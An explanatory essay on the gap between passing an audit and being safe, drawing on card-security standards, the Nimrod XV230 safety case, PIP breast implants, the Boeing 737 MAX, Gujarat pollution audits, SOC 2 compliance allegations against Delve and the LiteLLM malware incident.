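The study left out on-site audits, so it doesn't vindicate Carr. An on-site assessor, who can interview staff and inspect databases, may catch what a remote scan misses. Most small merchants never get an on-site audit. Rahaman and colleagues found that a scanner could verify the answers to only 31 of the 340 questions in the longest self-assessment questionnaire. For the rest, the bank has to rely on the merchant's honesty and competence.

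In 2016 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, ordered nine on-site assessors, including PricewaterhouseCoopers, Mandiant and Verizon, to explain how they carried out PCI DSS assessments. The FTC asked for sample assessments, details of how assessors and clients interact, and information on the other services the firms sold, such as forensic audits. Mogull had called the lack of limits on those services a major flaw. Trustwave, which had certified both Heartland and Target, was not among the nine. The FTC did not accuse any of the firms of poor work, so the orders are not evidence against the assessors, but they gave the agency access to assessments that the university researchers could not study.

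### The standard

If the standard was too weak, a careful company with a competent assessor could still have lost its customers' card numbers. The breaches are some evidence that it was. PCI DSS did not require Hannaford or Heartland to encrypt data inside their networks, and its rule on contractors' logins did not cover the login stolen in the Target breach.

Stevens and colleagues looked for such gaps in the text itself. Of the 148 problems they thought would remain even if organisations complied perfectly with three American standards, 46 were in PCI DSS. They rated eight as high risk, 22 as moderate and 16 as low. An expert with 18 years' experience, from an organisation that belongs to the Council, reviewed 20 of the 46, including all eight high-risk ones. He confirmed 18 and thought the other two plausible. Experts in the study rejected three problems, all in the other two standards.

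In 29 of the 46 cases, the standard did not describe a process in enough detail. For example, it required assessors to check only a sample of systems for card data that the company should not have stored, although software could search all of them. It relied on anti-virus programs to protect against malicious software, but the gang that robbed Hannaford had tested its software against those programs. In another ten cases, the standard was ambiguous. For instance, it required companies to correct weaknesses that a penetration test had revealed, but did not specify a deadline or who was responsible.

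One rule gave companies a reason not to use automated monitoring for unauthorised wireless devices. Assessors had to make extra checks only if a company used it, so a company that feared failing those checks could leave the monitoring out. Stevens and colleagues considered this a low risk because the two controls affected by this sort of rule did not matter much.

The study read the standard literally and assumed that a company would do only what it required. This judges companies with other defences too harshly. One expert thought anti-virus software, for example, mattered less where a company also protected its network and user accounts in other ways. However, a literal reading is close to how audits work in practice, because all four experts had seen auditors go through a standard line by line as a checklist. The larger limitation is that the study identified ways in which a compliant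 company could come to harm but did not measure how many breaches they had caused.

Rahaman and colleagues instead called the standard comprehensive and blamed its enforcement. But they had planted only flaws that the rules already covered, and they left what the rules omit to later research. They showed that scanning firms don't reliably enforce the existing rules, which is compatible with Stevens and colleagues' finding that a company could follow those rules exactly and still be exposed.

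The Council has since rewritten the standard. Version 4.0 replaced version 3.2.1 at the end of March 2024. Verizon Business (2023) described version 4.0 as the largest change since 2004, with 64 new requirements. Version 4.0.1 followed in June 2024 and was still in use in March 2026, when an assessor signed the report that SAP (2026) published for its payments software.

Some of the changes address weaknesses that the researchers had found. Companies now have to list and authorise the scripts that run on their payment pages, a requirement relevant to the most common flaw in the 1,203 shops. Verizon also noted that version 4.0 puts more emphasis on whether a control achieves its purpose, but thought it was too early to tell whether companies would maintain their controls any better. In version 4.0.1, the Council relaxed the rule on security updates by returning to the older wording, which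 applies the 30-day installation deadline only to critical weaknesses.

Version 4 of the standard may have widened its scope less than Stevens and colleagues expected. Members of its working group told them that the draft already extended the rules from the part of the network that held card data to the whole network. But Verizon's 2024 report still describes the requirements as applying to "in-scope" systems, which suggests that the final version kept some limit.

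Verizon's 2024 report lists encrypting card numbers on trusted networks, as well as untrusted ones, among its examples of going beyond the standard's minimum. A company could therefore still comply while sending readable card numbers across its own private network, the gap that exposed Hannaford and Heartland. Visa encourages stronger protection by excusing eligible merchants from proving their compliance if at least 75% of their yearly transactions come through chip-card terminals, tokenization (which replaces the card number with a substitute) or an approved system that encrypts card data from end to end.

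## Have certified aircraft and medical implants failed in the same way?

A British military aircraft, a French breast implant and an American airliner all harmed people after passing certification, but the reasoning from "it passed" to "it is safe" failed at a different step in each case. Passing should be stronger evidence of safety in these fields than in card security. The gangs that robbed the card companies adapted to the defences they faced, whereas engineers who certify aircraft and implants usually look for physical faults, which don't adapt to inspections.

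### The fire on Nimrod XV230

The Nimrod was the Royal Air Force's maritime reconnaissance aircraft, developed from the Comet airliner. On 2 September 2006 one of them, XV230, refuelled in mid-air over Afghanistan. Soon afterwards the crew received warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor, and the pilots turned for Kandahar airfield. A Harrier pilot saw the aircraft explode about six minutes after the first warning, as Haddon-Cave recounted in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013). All 14 people on board died. They could not have put out the fire, because it was in a part of the lower fuselage that they couldn't reach and that had no automatic extinguishing system.

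Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister known for aviation cases, led the independent inquiry that the Defence Secretary ordered. He published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints the executive summary.

The danger came from fuel and heat in the same small space. The Nimrod had a cross-feed duct, a pipe that carried hot air from one engine to another. According to the Society of Petroleum Engineers, this let the crew shut down engines in flight and restart them. The duct ran close to fuel pipes along the bottom of the No. 7 Tank Dry Bay, a compartment beside a fuel tank that was supposed to stay free of fuel. Any fuel that got in could touch metal at about 400 degrees.

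Haddon-Cave traced the flaw to three stages of design. Hawker Siddeley, the original manufacturer, fitted the duct in about 1969. In about 1979 British Aerospace added a cooling unit that drew its air from the same duct, so the duct was hot for much of each flight, not just during engine starts. In about 1989 British Aerospace made mid-air refuelling a permanent feature. Refuelling could push fuel out through a relief valve on a tank just in front of the bay. The fuel could then run back along the outside of the fuselage and seep in through joints and seals.

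Nobody can be certain that this is what happened to XV230. Enemy activity cut short the examination of the crash site, and most of the wreckage later disappeared, so the RAF's Board of Inquiry worked from photographs and recovered recording equipment. Haddon-Cave still had no doubt that the duct had ignited the fire. He thought the fuel most likely came from an overflow during refuelling, and next most likely from a leaking coupling between two fuel pipes.

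If the overflow explanation is correct, no part of the aircraft failed. The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, from the Military Aviation Authority, the regulator that the Ministry of Defence set up after the review, notes that the duct and the valve were both working as designed and that people had maintained and flown the aircraft correctly. This is compatible with Haddon-Cave's description of the loss in speeches as a pure technical failure, because he meant that the cause was engineering and not enemy fire. An inspector who compared each component with its specification would have found nothing wrong. Finding the danger required considering the whole compartment and how fuel might reach the duct.

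### Three organisations and one safety case

Ministry of Defence regulations introduced in September 2002 required a safety case for military aircraft, a written argument, backed by evidence, that the aircraft was safe enough for its job. The review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, put the cost of the Nimrod's safety case at more than £400,000 and dated the work from April 2001 to March 2005, ending about a year and a half before the crash.

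BAE Systems, which had inherited the original manufacturers' business, carried out the first two phases of the work, and the ministry's own Nimrod team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The arrangement looks sensible on paper because it combines the maker's knowledge of the design, the owner's responsibility for the aircraft and an outsider's check on both.

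BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the cross-feed duct, had both labels. The company had recorded the danger that probably destroyed XV230 but had not properly assessed it. At handover meetings in 2004, its managers gave the impression that they had finished the task and, according to Haddon-Cave, deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open.

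Either of the other two organisations could have found this out by reading the reports. The ministry's team did not read them carefully, and it had given the project to a fairly junior person without enough supervision. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of them, contrary to the regulations and standards it was supposed to apply. Haddon-Cave said in his 2017 speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session.

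The ministry's team then had to decide how serious the remaining hazards were. It rated H73 "Tolerable", which Haddon-Cave considered plainly wrong. Army Technology reported that at the inquest the team's leader, George Baber, acknowledged mistakes in the hazard assessment and said that having fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot air pipe was a "fundamental design flaw".

The finished document also described an aircraft that did not exist. The Military Aviation Authority lists several claims in it that were false.

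| Claim in the safety case | The aircraft in service |
|---|---|
| The area around the bay had equipment to detect and put out a fire | It had neither |
| The cross-feed duct was in use only while engines were starting | Crews used it routinely throughout flights, to supply the extra cooling unit |
| Insulation kept the outside of the hot pipes cooler than the air inside them | The insulation had gaps, was missing in some places and was in poor condition in others |
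| A fuel coupling would leak about once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988, and about once a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006 |

The estimate in the last row was badly wrong. One leak a fortnight is 26 a year. If the estimate was for the whole aircraft, a fleet would have had to fly 26 million hours a year to leak that often, which is about 3,000 aircraft in the air day and night. If it was for each coupling, the error was smaller, but the Authority still judged the estimate far too optimistic.

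Crews and mechanics at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, could have corrected most of the table from memory, but Haddon-Cave found that they had played no part in writing the safety case and that very few knew it existed. Even those few would have had trouble consulting it, because the complete version was accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site.

The false claim about fire protection probably did the most damage. It made the hazard look less serious, and readers who believed that the compartment could detect and extinguish its own fires had little reason to investigate how one might start there.

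### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave thought the whole exercise had been undermined because almost everybody involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of successful flying. They treated the safety case as a way to document what they already believed.

The belief had some basis. A product's record in use is evidence about the product itself, and is often better evidence than a procedure. Thirty years of flying without a fire of this kind suggests that the average risk on each of those flights was low. But it is much weaker evidence about later flights, because the conditions had changed. The RAF was using the Nimrod heavily over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, mid-air refuelling had become part of the design only halfway through the aircraft's life, and the ministry kept postponing the aircraft's retirement.

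The Nimrod's safety record was also worse than the assumption implied. The Military Aviation Authority lists three Nimrods the RAF had already lost. One hit a flock of birds, and another stalled too low to recover. The crew of the third ditched it after an electrical and mechanical failure punctured a fuel tank and started a fire they could not put out. None of these accidents had the same cause as the loss of XV230, but the third should have led anyone writing a safety case to examine the risks from fuel and fire.

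A more direct warning came in November 2004, when a hot air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. The ministry's team still had about four months of work left on the safety case. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* reports that the ministry tended to treat such incidents as one-offs and did not consider what this one meant for the rest of the fleet. It also cites the review's point that, judged by past accidents, the space shuttle Challenger and the Piper Alpha oil platform would have looked safe the day before each disaster.

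People who are already confident of a conclusion look for evidence that supports it. The purpose of the Nimrod safety case was to find ways the aircraft might be unsafe, but it became what the review called an archaeological exercise, a search for old design documents that would support a finding of safety. If its writers would have called any aircraft safe after 30 years of flying, the safety case could not distinguish dangerous aircraft from safe ones.

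The ministry's team was also under considerable pressure. The Nimrod Review's *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* describes a 1998 airworthiness report that warned of low staffing, declining experience and shrinking resources in the Nimrod force. Its concerns were dismissed in the notes of a meeting that September as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The organisation that maintained the fleet then had to cut its costs by 20% over about five years, while the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan increased the demand for flights. Baber told the review that he had at times felt "abandoned" by his superiors. Haddon-Cave thought these pressures partly explained the team's failures but did not excuse them.

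### Which steps broke on the Nimrod

The first step in inferring safety from a pass is that people followed the rules, and here they didn't. QinetiQ approved work it had not read, and the ministry's team neglected its own safety management plan and never properly appointed an independent adviser to audit the case. The third step, that the assessment covered the parts that matter, also failed, because the assessors left the fatal hazard open and then misjudged it. The fourth step, that the result holds in real use, failed because the document described neither the aircraft's condition nor how crews flew it.

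It is less clear whether the second step, that the rules were enough, also failed. Haddon-Cave wrote that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risks and prevented the accident. If so, the requirement was good but people carried it out badly. There is solid evidence for the first half of his claim, that such a safety case would have identified the risks, because H73 was already on the list and anyone who had inspected the bay would have found no fire extinguisher in it.

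The second half depends on what the ministry would have done next. A competent team might have assessed H73 and still accepted the risk, particularly if, like the actual team, it had missed the overflow route. But the ministry had remedies available. After the accident it stopped refuelling Nimrods in the air and inspected their systems more thoroughly, according to the Defence Secretary's statement on WiredGov. These steps made a fire less likely, regardless of the aircraft's paperwork.

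Haddon-Cave also faulted the rules, calling the ministry's safety case regime ineffective and wasteful, but he wanted to keep and reform it. His proposals belong with the other kinds of evidence that safety engineers ask for.

### PIP breast implants

In the Nimrod case, everyone who approved the aircraft seems to have believed it was safe. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), however, sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone, and the safeguards had to catch a manufacturer that was hiding what it did.

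European law put implants of this kind in the most strictly regulated class of medical devices. Under the directive then in force, a manufacturer had to involve a notified body before selling them. A notified body is an organisation authorised by a national government to check whether devices meet the legal requirements. PIP appointed TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company. According to Brick Court Chambers' *Comfort for notified body in breast implant case* (2017), TÜV Rheinland's role was to audit PIP's quality system for certification.

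A quality system is the set of procedures by which a company designs its product, chooses its materials, checks each batch and keeps records. An auditor who examines one collects process evidence. That evidence can be useful, because a company with no procedure for checking its silicone will eventually use a bad batch. But it is useful only if the factory also follows the procedures when no auditor is present.

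In 2010 the French authorities established that PIP had used industrial silicone that did not meet the quality standards. Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008, had them removed. PIP had become insolvent, so she sued TÜV Rheinland in the German courts. The case reached the European Union's highest court, the Court of Justice, which was asked what the directive required of a notified body (*Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, 2017).

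According to a summary of the judgment by European Sources Online (2017), the court decided that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine the devices or go through the manufacturer's business records. If there was evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, however, the body had to take all the steps needed to fulfil its obligations. Both parts make sense as a reading of the directive, but together they leave a gap, because the checks that a notified body had no general duty to make were the ones most likely to produce such evidence.

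Those three checks would also have been the hardest for PIP to defeat. A company that knows the date of an audit can put approved silicone on the shelf beforehand. Falsifying a chemical analysis is harder when the tester has bought the implants from a distributor or taken them from a hospital's stock. The accounts might have revealed the fraud even without a laboratory, since a company that sells thousands of implants should have bought enough approved silicone to make them.

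The ruling did not clear notified bodies of all responsibility. Palmer and Campbell (2017), in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, point out that the court confirmed a notified body's role is to protect the people who receive the device. The court left each country's law to determine whether those people can claim damages from the notified body.

National courts had already disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. A commercial court in Toulon held the company liable to French victims in 2013, whether or not PIP had systematically deceived it, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. Every German court that had ruled on the question by then had found the company not liable. The Toulon judgment was not final, and appeals in the French litigation continued for years.

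TÜV Rheinland's liability is a separate question from how useful its certificate was to patients. The company might have done everything the directive required, and so owe Schmitt nothing under some countries' laws. Its certificate would still not have shown what gel was in her implants, because the company could issue it without anyone testing the gel. Stronger legal penalties might lead notified bodies to do more than the minimum, but a patient in 2008 could not have known whether the one that certified her implants had done so.

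Two of the four steps clearly failed. PIP did not follow the rules, and the assessment did not have to cover the silicone, which was the part that mattered. The IAF and ISO communiqué describes the same gap between a management system and its products for ISO 9001 certificates. Most people would expect that gap to be narrower for a medical implant.

A stricter standard for silicone would not have helped Schmitt, because PIP was already violating the existing one. TÜV Rheinland could audit the company's procedures without discovering the violation.

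### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The US Federal Aviation Administration had certified the design, and an assumption accepted during certification is central to the case.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their position changed the way the aircraft handled. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down when it was pointing too high relative to the oncoming air. Two sensors measured this angle, but the software used only one at a time. In both crashes the sensor in use gave a false reading, and the software repeatedly pushed down the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally.

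A design that depends on a single sensor can still be acceptable if the sensor's failure would do little harm. Boeing judged that the harm would be small, largely because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and respond with a procedure they already knew. But the faulty sensor also set off other cockpit warnings, so the crews had to work out what was happening while several alarms were going off, and they did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

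The assumption about pilots supported the decision about the sensor. An assessor who accepted that assumption could follow the rest of the analysis correctly and still approve a dangerous design. Whatever else went wrong between Boeing and the regulator, the second of the four steps failed, because an aircraft could satisfy the process while depending on a reaction that real crews would not reliably have. Unlike the Nimrod's safety case, the analysis could describe the hardware accurately and still reach the wrong answer.

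### What would have caught each fault

The three cases need different remedies. A laboratory could have exposed PIP by testing a few implants from a hospital shelf. The Nimrod's duct and relief valve would have passed the same sort of test, because they probably did what their designers intended. So would the 737 MAX's software, which pushed the nose down when its sensor readings triggered it.

Careful reading of BAE Systems' own reports would have been enough to stop the Nimrod safety case, because the company had marked the unfinished hazards in them. Careful reading would have done much less against PIP, because a company that is deceiving its auditor can keep its documents in good order. More independence would not have helped much in either case unless the independent party also did some checking. QinetiQ was independent of BAE Systems, and TÜV Rheinland was a separate company from PIP.

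For the 737 MAX, somebody had to doubt a claim about how pilots would react. An assessor could have put ordinary airline crews in a simulator without telling them what was coming, given them the false reading with all its alarms, and timed their reactions. That is an unusual kind of product evidence because it tests the aircraft together with its pilots. The Nimrod's assessors needed similar evidence about the duct, and they could have got it by asking a crew when they used it.

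The card breaches resemble the PIP and 737 MAX cases more than the Nimrod case. The encryption rules had a gap that exposed Hannaford and Heartland, much as the 737 MAX's approval allowed a single sensor. Target's certificate left out part of its network, as PIP's left out the implants. None of the card breaches closely matches the Nimrod case, in which the assessors all believed they already knew the answer.

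All three approvals in this section rested on a claim that somebody could have checked directly: that the bay could put out a fire, that the implants contained the approved silicone, and that pilots would react in time. Each check would have been small compared with the harm it could have prevented.

The claims that mattered are easier to pick out afterwards. A safety case for an aircraft contains hundreds of claims, most of them true, and an assessor with a fixed budget can't know in advance which one will turn out to be important. But an assessor who could check only a few claims in each of these cases would have had good reason to start with the ones that mattered. BAE Systems had already labelled H73 a fire hazard and left it open, the silicone was the main ingredient of the implant, and Boeing's case for using one sensor depended on the pilots.

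## Why do audits turn into box-ticking?

The people who approved the Nimrod, the PIP implants and the 737 MAX could easily have checked the claims that mattered, but didn't. Carelessness explains part of this, but even careful auditors work under pressures that favour paperwork over checking. The client usually hires and pays them, and knows when they are coming. Records are quicker to examine than the work itself. Many of the people who ask for a certificate never read the report behind it.

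### When the client pays

In many industries the company under audit chooses and pays its auditor and can hire another the next year, so a strict auditor risks losing business to a lenient one. The effect of this conflict of interest is hard to measure because researchers need the true result as well as the reported one. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) obtained both for *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* by working with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

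Since 1996 Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to commission an annual environmental audit. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, samples the plant's air and water emissions, and sends the results to the plant and the regulator. On paper the scheme had strong safeguards. Every audit team needed four members with relevant degrees, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

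Audits were so cheap that these safeguards probably weren't working. Plants that hired their own auditors paid about 24,000 rupees on average, a little under $500 at the time. Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in their sample, cost about 40,000 rupees. An auditor charging 24,000 for that work either lost money or skipped some of the measurements.

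The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers assigned about half of them at random to a reformed audit for 2009 and 2010 and left the rest under the usual rules.

| | Usual audit | Reformed audit |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
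| Check on the readings | Very little | A 20% chance that an engineering college would repeat them unannounced |

In the second year the researchers also tied auditors' fees to accuracy. The half whose readings best matched the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of that year, the colleges also took unannounced measurements at a sample of plants audited under the usual rules. At those plants, 29% of audits falsely reported readings within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. Auditors working under the reform were 23 percentage points less likely to report a false pass, a drop of about 80%.

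The gap was widest for particulate matter, the fine dust and soot that damages people's lungs. In a summary of the study, Duflo and colleagues report that auditors under the usual system found 7% of plants over the limit when 59% actually were. If both figures describe the same plants, at least 52 of every 59 plants over the limit passed. Even if every plant within the limit also passed, those plants would be at most about 1.14 times as likely to pass as plants over the limit. A pass would therefore raise the chance that a plant was within the limit from 41% to 44% at most.

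The same audit firms reported accurately more often when the plant wasn't choosing and paying them, so the reform did not work simply by attracting more honest firms. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both systems at once, and the improvement remained when Duflo and colleagues compared the same firm's work under each.

Pollution was also lower at the reformed plants. In a separate survey about six months after the last audit visit, their average was down by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the normal spread between readings. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, which makes sense because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so they had the most to lose from an honest report.

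The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from removing the plant's control over the fee. They argued that the changes depend on each other. Higher pay alone would leave room for bribes. Random checks alone would do little if plants could still choose a lenient auditor, and random assignment alone would not help if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring. They also warned that the results might not carry over to other industries or countries. Still, few auditing studies compare two randomly chosen groups and also measure the harm the audit is meant to prevent.

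The regulator thought the old reports were too inaccurate to use for enforcement, so it reviewed them mostly as a formality. Industry then went to court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator did not follow up on them. Auditors had little reason to measure carefully when the regulator would not use the results.

### When the client knows the date

In both groups, plants and auditors agreed the dates of audit visits in advance. Duflo and colleagues point out that a plant could switch on its pollution-control equipment or run its boiler at a lower load for the visit. The repeat measurements were unannounced, so some of the difference between the audit and repeat readings may be due to plants temporarily reducing pollution rather than auditors being dishonest.

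Preparation can't explain most of the difference, though. The reformed plants also knew when their auditors were coming, and they had more reason to clean up beforehand because the auditor was more likely to report what he found. Yet their auditors' readings were higher than those at the other plants, by 50% to 70% of the gap between audits and repeat measurements there.

Preparation affects audits in other fields too. Companies make last-minute repairs before a card-security inspection, for example. An announced audit is evidence of what an organisation can do when it tries, rather than what it usually does, so a failure is more informative than a pass. A kitchen that can't produce a clean chopping board with a month's notice is very unlikely to have one on an ordinary Saturday, but a kitchen that passes might have bought a new board that morning.

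There are good reasons to announce most visits. Auditors need to interview particular people, see records that take time to collect and sometimes enter places that are dangerous without a guide. Advance notice can also prompt repairs that do lasting good. Only some visits need to be a surprise. In Gujarat, a one-in-five chance of an unannounced repeat visit, combined with other changes, was enough to make auditors report more accurately.

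### When records replace the work

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan published an influential explanation of why an organisation's official procedures drift away from what its staff do. They argued that organisations adopt many of their departments, job titles, written policies and planning procedures because regulators, customers and funders expect them. Having these makes an organisation look legitimate, which brings it money and support even if they do not improve its work.

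Rules that look right from outside often get in the way of daily work, so managers maintain the formal structure for outsiders and let staff do the job as they see fit. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. They also expected such organisations to avoid close inspection, which would expose the gap between rules and practice, and to rely on everyone's good faith instead. The Nimrod safety case, which the aircraft's crews had no part in writing, fits this description closely.

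Meyer and Rowan's paper made a theoretical argument and did not measure how common decoupling is. Decoupled organisations don't necessarily do bad work, since skilled staff may do an excellent job while ignoring a manual that nobody should follow. But the manual is still a problem for outsiders who rely on it, because it doesn't describe how the work is done, whether that work is good or bad.

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, applied a similar idea to auditing in his book *The Audit Society* (1997). He was writing mainly about Britain, where audits had spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and other public services. An auditor can't watch a hospital treat every patient, but she can examine how the hospital monitors its own care, for example whether it has a policy on infections, records each case and holds meetings to discuss them.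 Power called this "the control of control", because the auditor checks the system that is supposed to check the work.

To pass an audit of this kind, an organisation must produce things an auditor can examine, and Power thought this could go wrong in two ways. The organisation might decouple the audit from its work, with a few people producing records for the auditor while everyone else carries on as before. Or the audit might change the work itself, so that staff start to care more about what the auditor measures than about the purpose of the job. Documenting the work also takes time away from doing it, for example when a nurse spends an hour recording care instead of giving it.

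Auditing a control system can be useful. Financial auditors do it because a large company may have millions of transactions, and a control that reliably catches errors makes all of them more trustworthy. But the audit's value depends on whether the auditor tests the controls as well as reading the records. An inspector who only reads the fridge log learns that someone filled it in. If she also checks the log against her own thermometer, she learns whether she can trust it for the days when she wasn't there. The second check takes a few minutes, but an auditor with a fixed fee and a long list of documents has little incentive to make it.

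### When reassurance is the product

Audits also have an audience, as Schneier's security theater does. Airport passengers see the queue, the scanner and the uniforms, but not how often the screeners miss something. Undercover government testers have repeatedly carried prohibited items through American checkpoints. Such covert tests are product evidence because they measure whether the checkpoint stops weapons. Screening that misses some weapons can still deter an attacker who doesn't know the odds, but a passenger who feels safer because of the queue isn't responding to the detection rate.

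Schneier later partly defended security theater. His example was the electronic bracelet that some hospitals put on newborns, which sets off an alarm if somebody carries the baby out. Strangers abduct babies from hospitals so rarely that the bracelets can't prevent much harm, but parents worry about it anyway, and a cheap bracelet calms them. He argued that security is both a fact and a feeling, and that theater is useful when people feel less safe than they are.

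By the same reasoning, theater is harmful when people already feel safer than they are, and a certificate can easily make them feel that way. A meaningless certificate may simply spare customers some worry if the supplier is secure, but if it isn't, the certificate may persuade them to hand over data they would otherwise have kept, much as the MOT led some British drivers to skip servicing.

The buyer may not mind a box-ticking audit. A purchasing manager who asks every supplier for a certificate can defend his choice if one later loses the company's data, whether or not he read the report. The supplier wants to close the sale, and Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* notes that compliance with the usual security standards can decide who wins contracts with large businesses and governments. Neither needs the audit to find problems, and both save time if it finds none.

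### SOC 2 and ISO 27001

Business customers commonly ask software companies for a SOC 2 report and an ISO 27001 certificate. Both are voluntary and mainly concern the company's controls.

SOC 2 comes from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. An accounting firm examines a company's controls over one or more of five areas: security, availability, processing integrity (whether systems process data correctly), confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months, which the accountant must check by testing samples. Type 2 is therefore stronger evidence, provided the accountant does the tests.

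ISO 27001 is the information-security counterpart of ISO 9001. It requires a company to run a management system in which it identifies its security risks, chooses controls for them and keeps reviewing the results. According to TechInformed, certification requires an independent audit to confirm that the company conforms to the standard.

The AICPA also requires accountants who perform SOC 2 audits to be independent, both in fact and in appearance. A company may pay consultants or buy software to help it prepare, but whoever sets up the controls should not also judge whether they work.

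### The allegations against Delve

Delve, an American start-up founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies prepare for these audits, and promised to cut the work from months to days. In March 2026, in a post titled *Delve*, an anonymous customer accused the company of faking the process (DeepDelver, 2026). The post followed a leak in which a spreadsheet containing clients' audit reports was open to the public. Delve denies the accusations, which remain unproven.

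According to DeepDelver, Delve's software gave each customer ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place, the same ten risks for its risk assessment, and three invented security incidents to accept as a drill. Customers could publish a web page listing their security measures before doing any work, and the list included tests that DeepDelver's company never carried out. DeepDelver also alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions and that the audit firms signed them without checking.

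WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* summarises DeepDelver's count of the leaked documents, in which 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports shared the same standard text, and all 259 Type 2 reports contained the same typo and the same meaningless string of letters as test data. The figures come from DeepDelver, the accuser, and WeMoral has a commercial interest in the story because it sells whistleblowing software.

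Delve replied that it does not conduct audits, independent licensed auditors issue the final reports, and customers can bring their own auditor. In April its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, said the company had grown too fast and fallen short of its own standard. He apologised to customers and offered them free repeat audits and penetration tests. Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin founder breaks silence on allegations against startup Delve* reports that he also said the accuser had bought the service under false pretences, taken internal data and used it in a smear campaign. Delve called the posts a mix of fabricated claims and data taken out of context, and said policy templates are standard across the industry.

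The template defence explains some of the accusations better than others. Two companies can reasonably start from the same password policy, and an accountant can use the same wording to describe the same test. It is much harder to explain why unrelated companies would have the same gibberish as test data if somebody had tested each of them. If the leaked reports are genuine and DeepDelver has described them accurately, the repeated gibberish would be strong evidence that some of the testing wasn't done. Delve's claim that the accuser took internal data suggests that at least some of the material came from its systems, but Delve disputes what the material shows.

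DeepDelver's account of the customer's own behaviour is easier to believe because it is embarrassing. By its own account, the company noticed that the ready-made policies described protections it didn't have, but adopted them anyway because nobody had time to rewrite them. It knew this would mislead clients and investors who read them. It also used the inaccurate web page to close deals.

The low price should have been a warning, as it was in Gujarat. DeepDelver says that Delve first offered SOC 2 alone for $15,000, then offered SOC 2, ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test for $6,000 once the company mentioned a competitor. Even if the whole $6,000 had gone to the test, that would have been $30 an hour.

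Delve's alleged relationship with auditors would also create a stronger conflict of interest than the one in Gujarat. DeepDelver estimates that over six months more than 99% of Delve's clients went through two audit firms. An auditor who gets hundreds of clients through one software company has more to lose by displeasing it than an auditor has by displeasing a single plant. DeepDelver was also told that no Delve customer had ever failed an audit. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because preparation software is meant to help clients pass, and a company that isn't ready may wait.

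Delve faced several consequences even though there was no finding that it had committed fraud. Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed it, parted ways with the company. The other founder, Selin Kocalar, played this down, according to The Tech (2026), the student newspaper at MIT, where the founders had studied. WeMoral reports a class action against Delve in California, dated 21 April. It also says that the AICPA's peer review body has told reviewers to look out for identical risk assessments and testing across different clients, though only WeMoral's article makes this claim. Bloomberg Law's *AI Talent Recruiter Mercor Hit With Suit Over March Data Breach* describes another proposed class action, in which job applicants and workers accuse the recruiting firm Mercor and two of its suppliers, Delve and LiteLLM, of negligently failing to protect personal information exposed in the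 breach. No court has yet tested the plaintiffs' claims.

### Would a genuine audit have protected LiteLLM?

LiteLLM makes software that lets developers use more than 100 AI models through one interface. It had advertised SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certification, and TechCrunch reported that Delve had handled the work. On 24 March 2026, days after the accusations against Delve became public, attackers published two LiteLLM releases containing malware. The malware sent the attackers passwords, access keys and other login details from computers that installed the releases.

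According to TechInformed, attackers used stolen credentials on 19 March to publish malicious versions of Trivy, a free security scanner. LiteLLM ran Trivy automatically when building new releases and had not specified which version to use, so it could receive a newly published one without anybody choosing it. The build system also held long-lasting credentials for publishing releases, so the attackers could publish under LiteLLM's name. The malicious LiteLLM releases stayed available for about 40 minutes before PyPI, the public library for Python software, quarantined them. A researcher discovered the malware because a bug in it made computers crash.

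Nobody has established that LiteLLM's audit was fake, although the timing may suggest that a fake audit let the attackers in. The breach is poor evidence of a bad audit, about as unreliable as using a passed audit to infer safety. Genuine certificates did not stop the card thefts at Hannaford, Heartland or Target.

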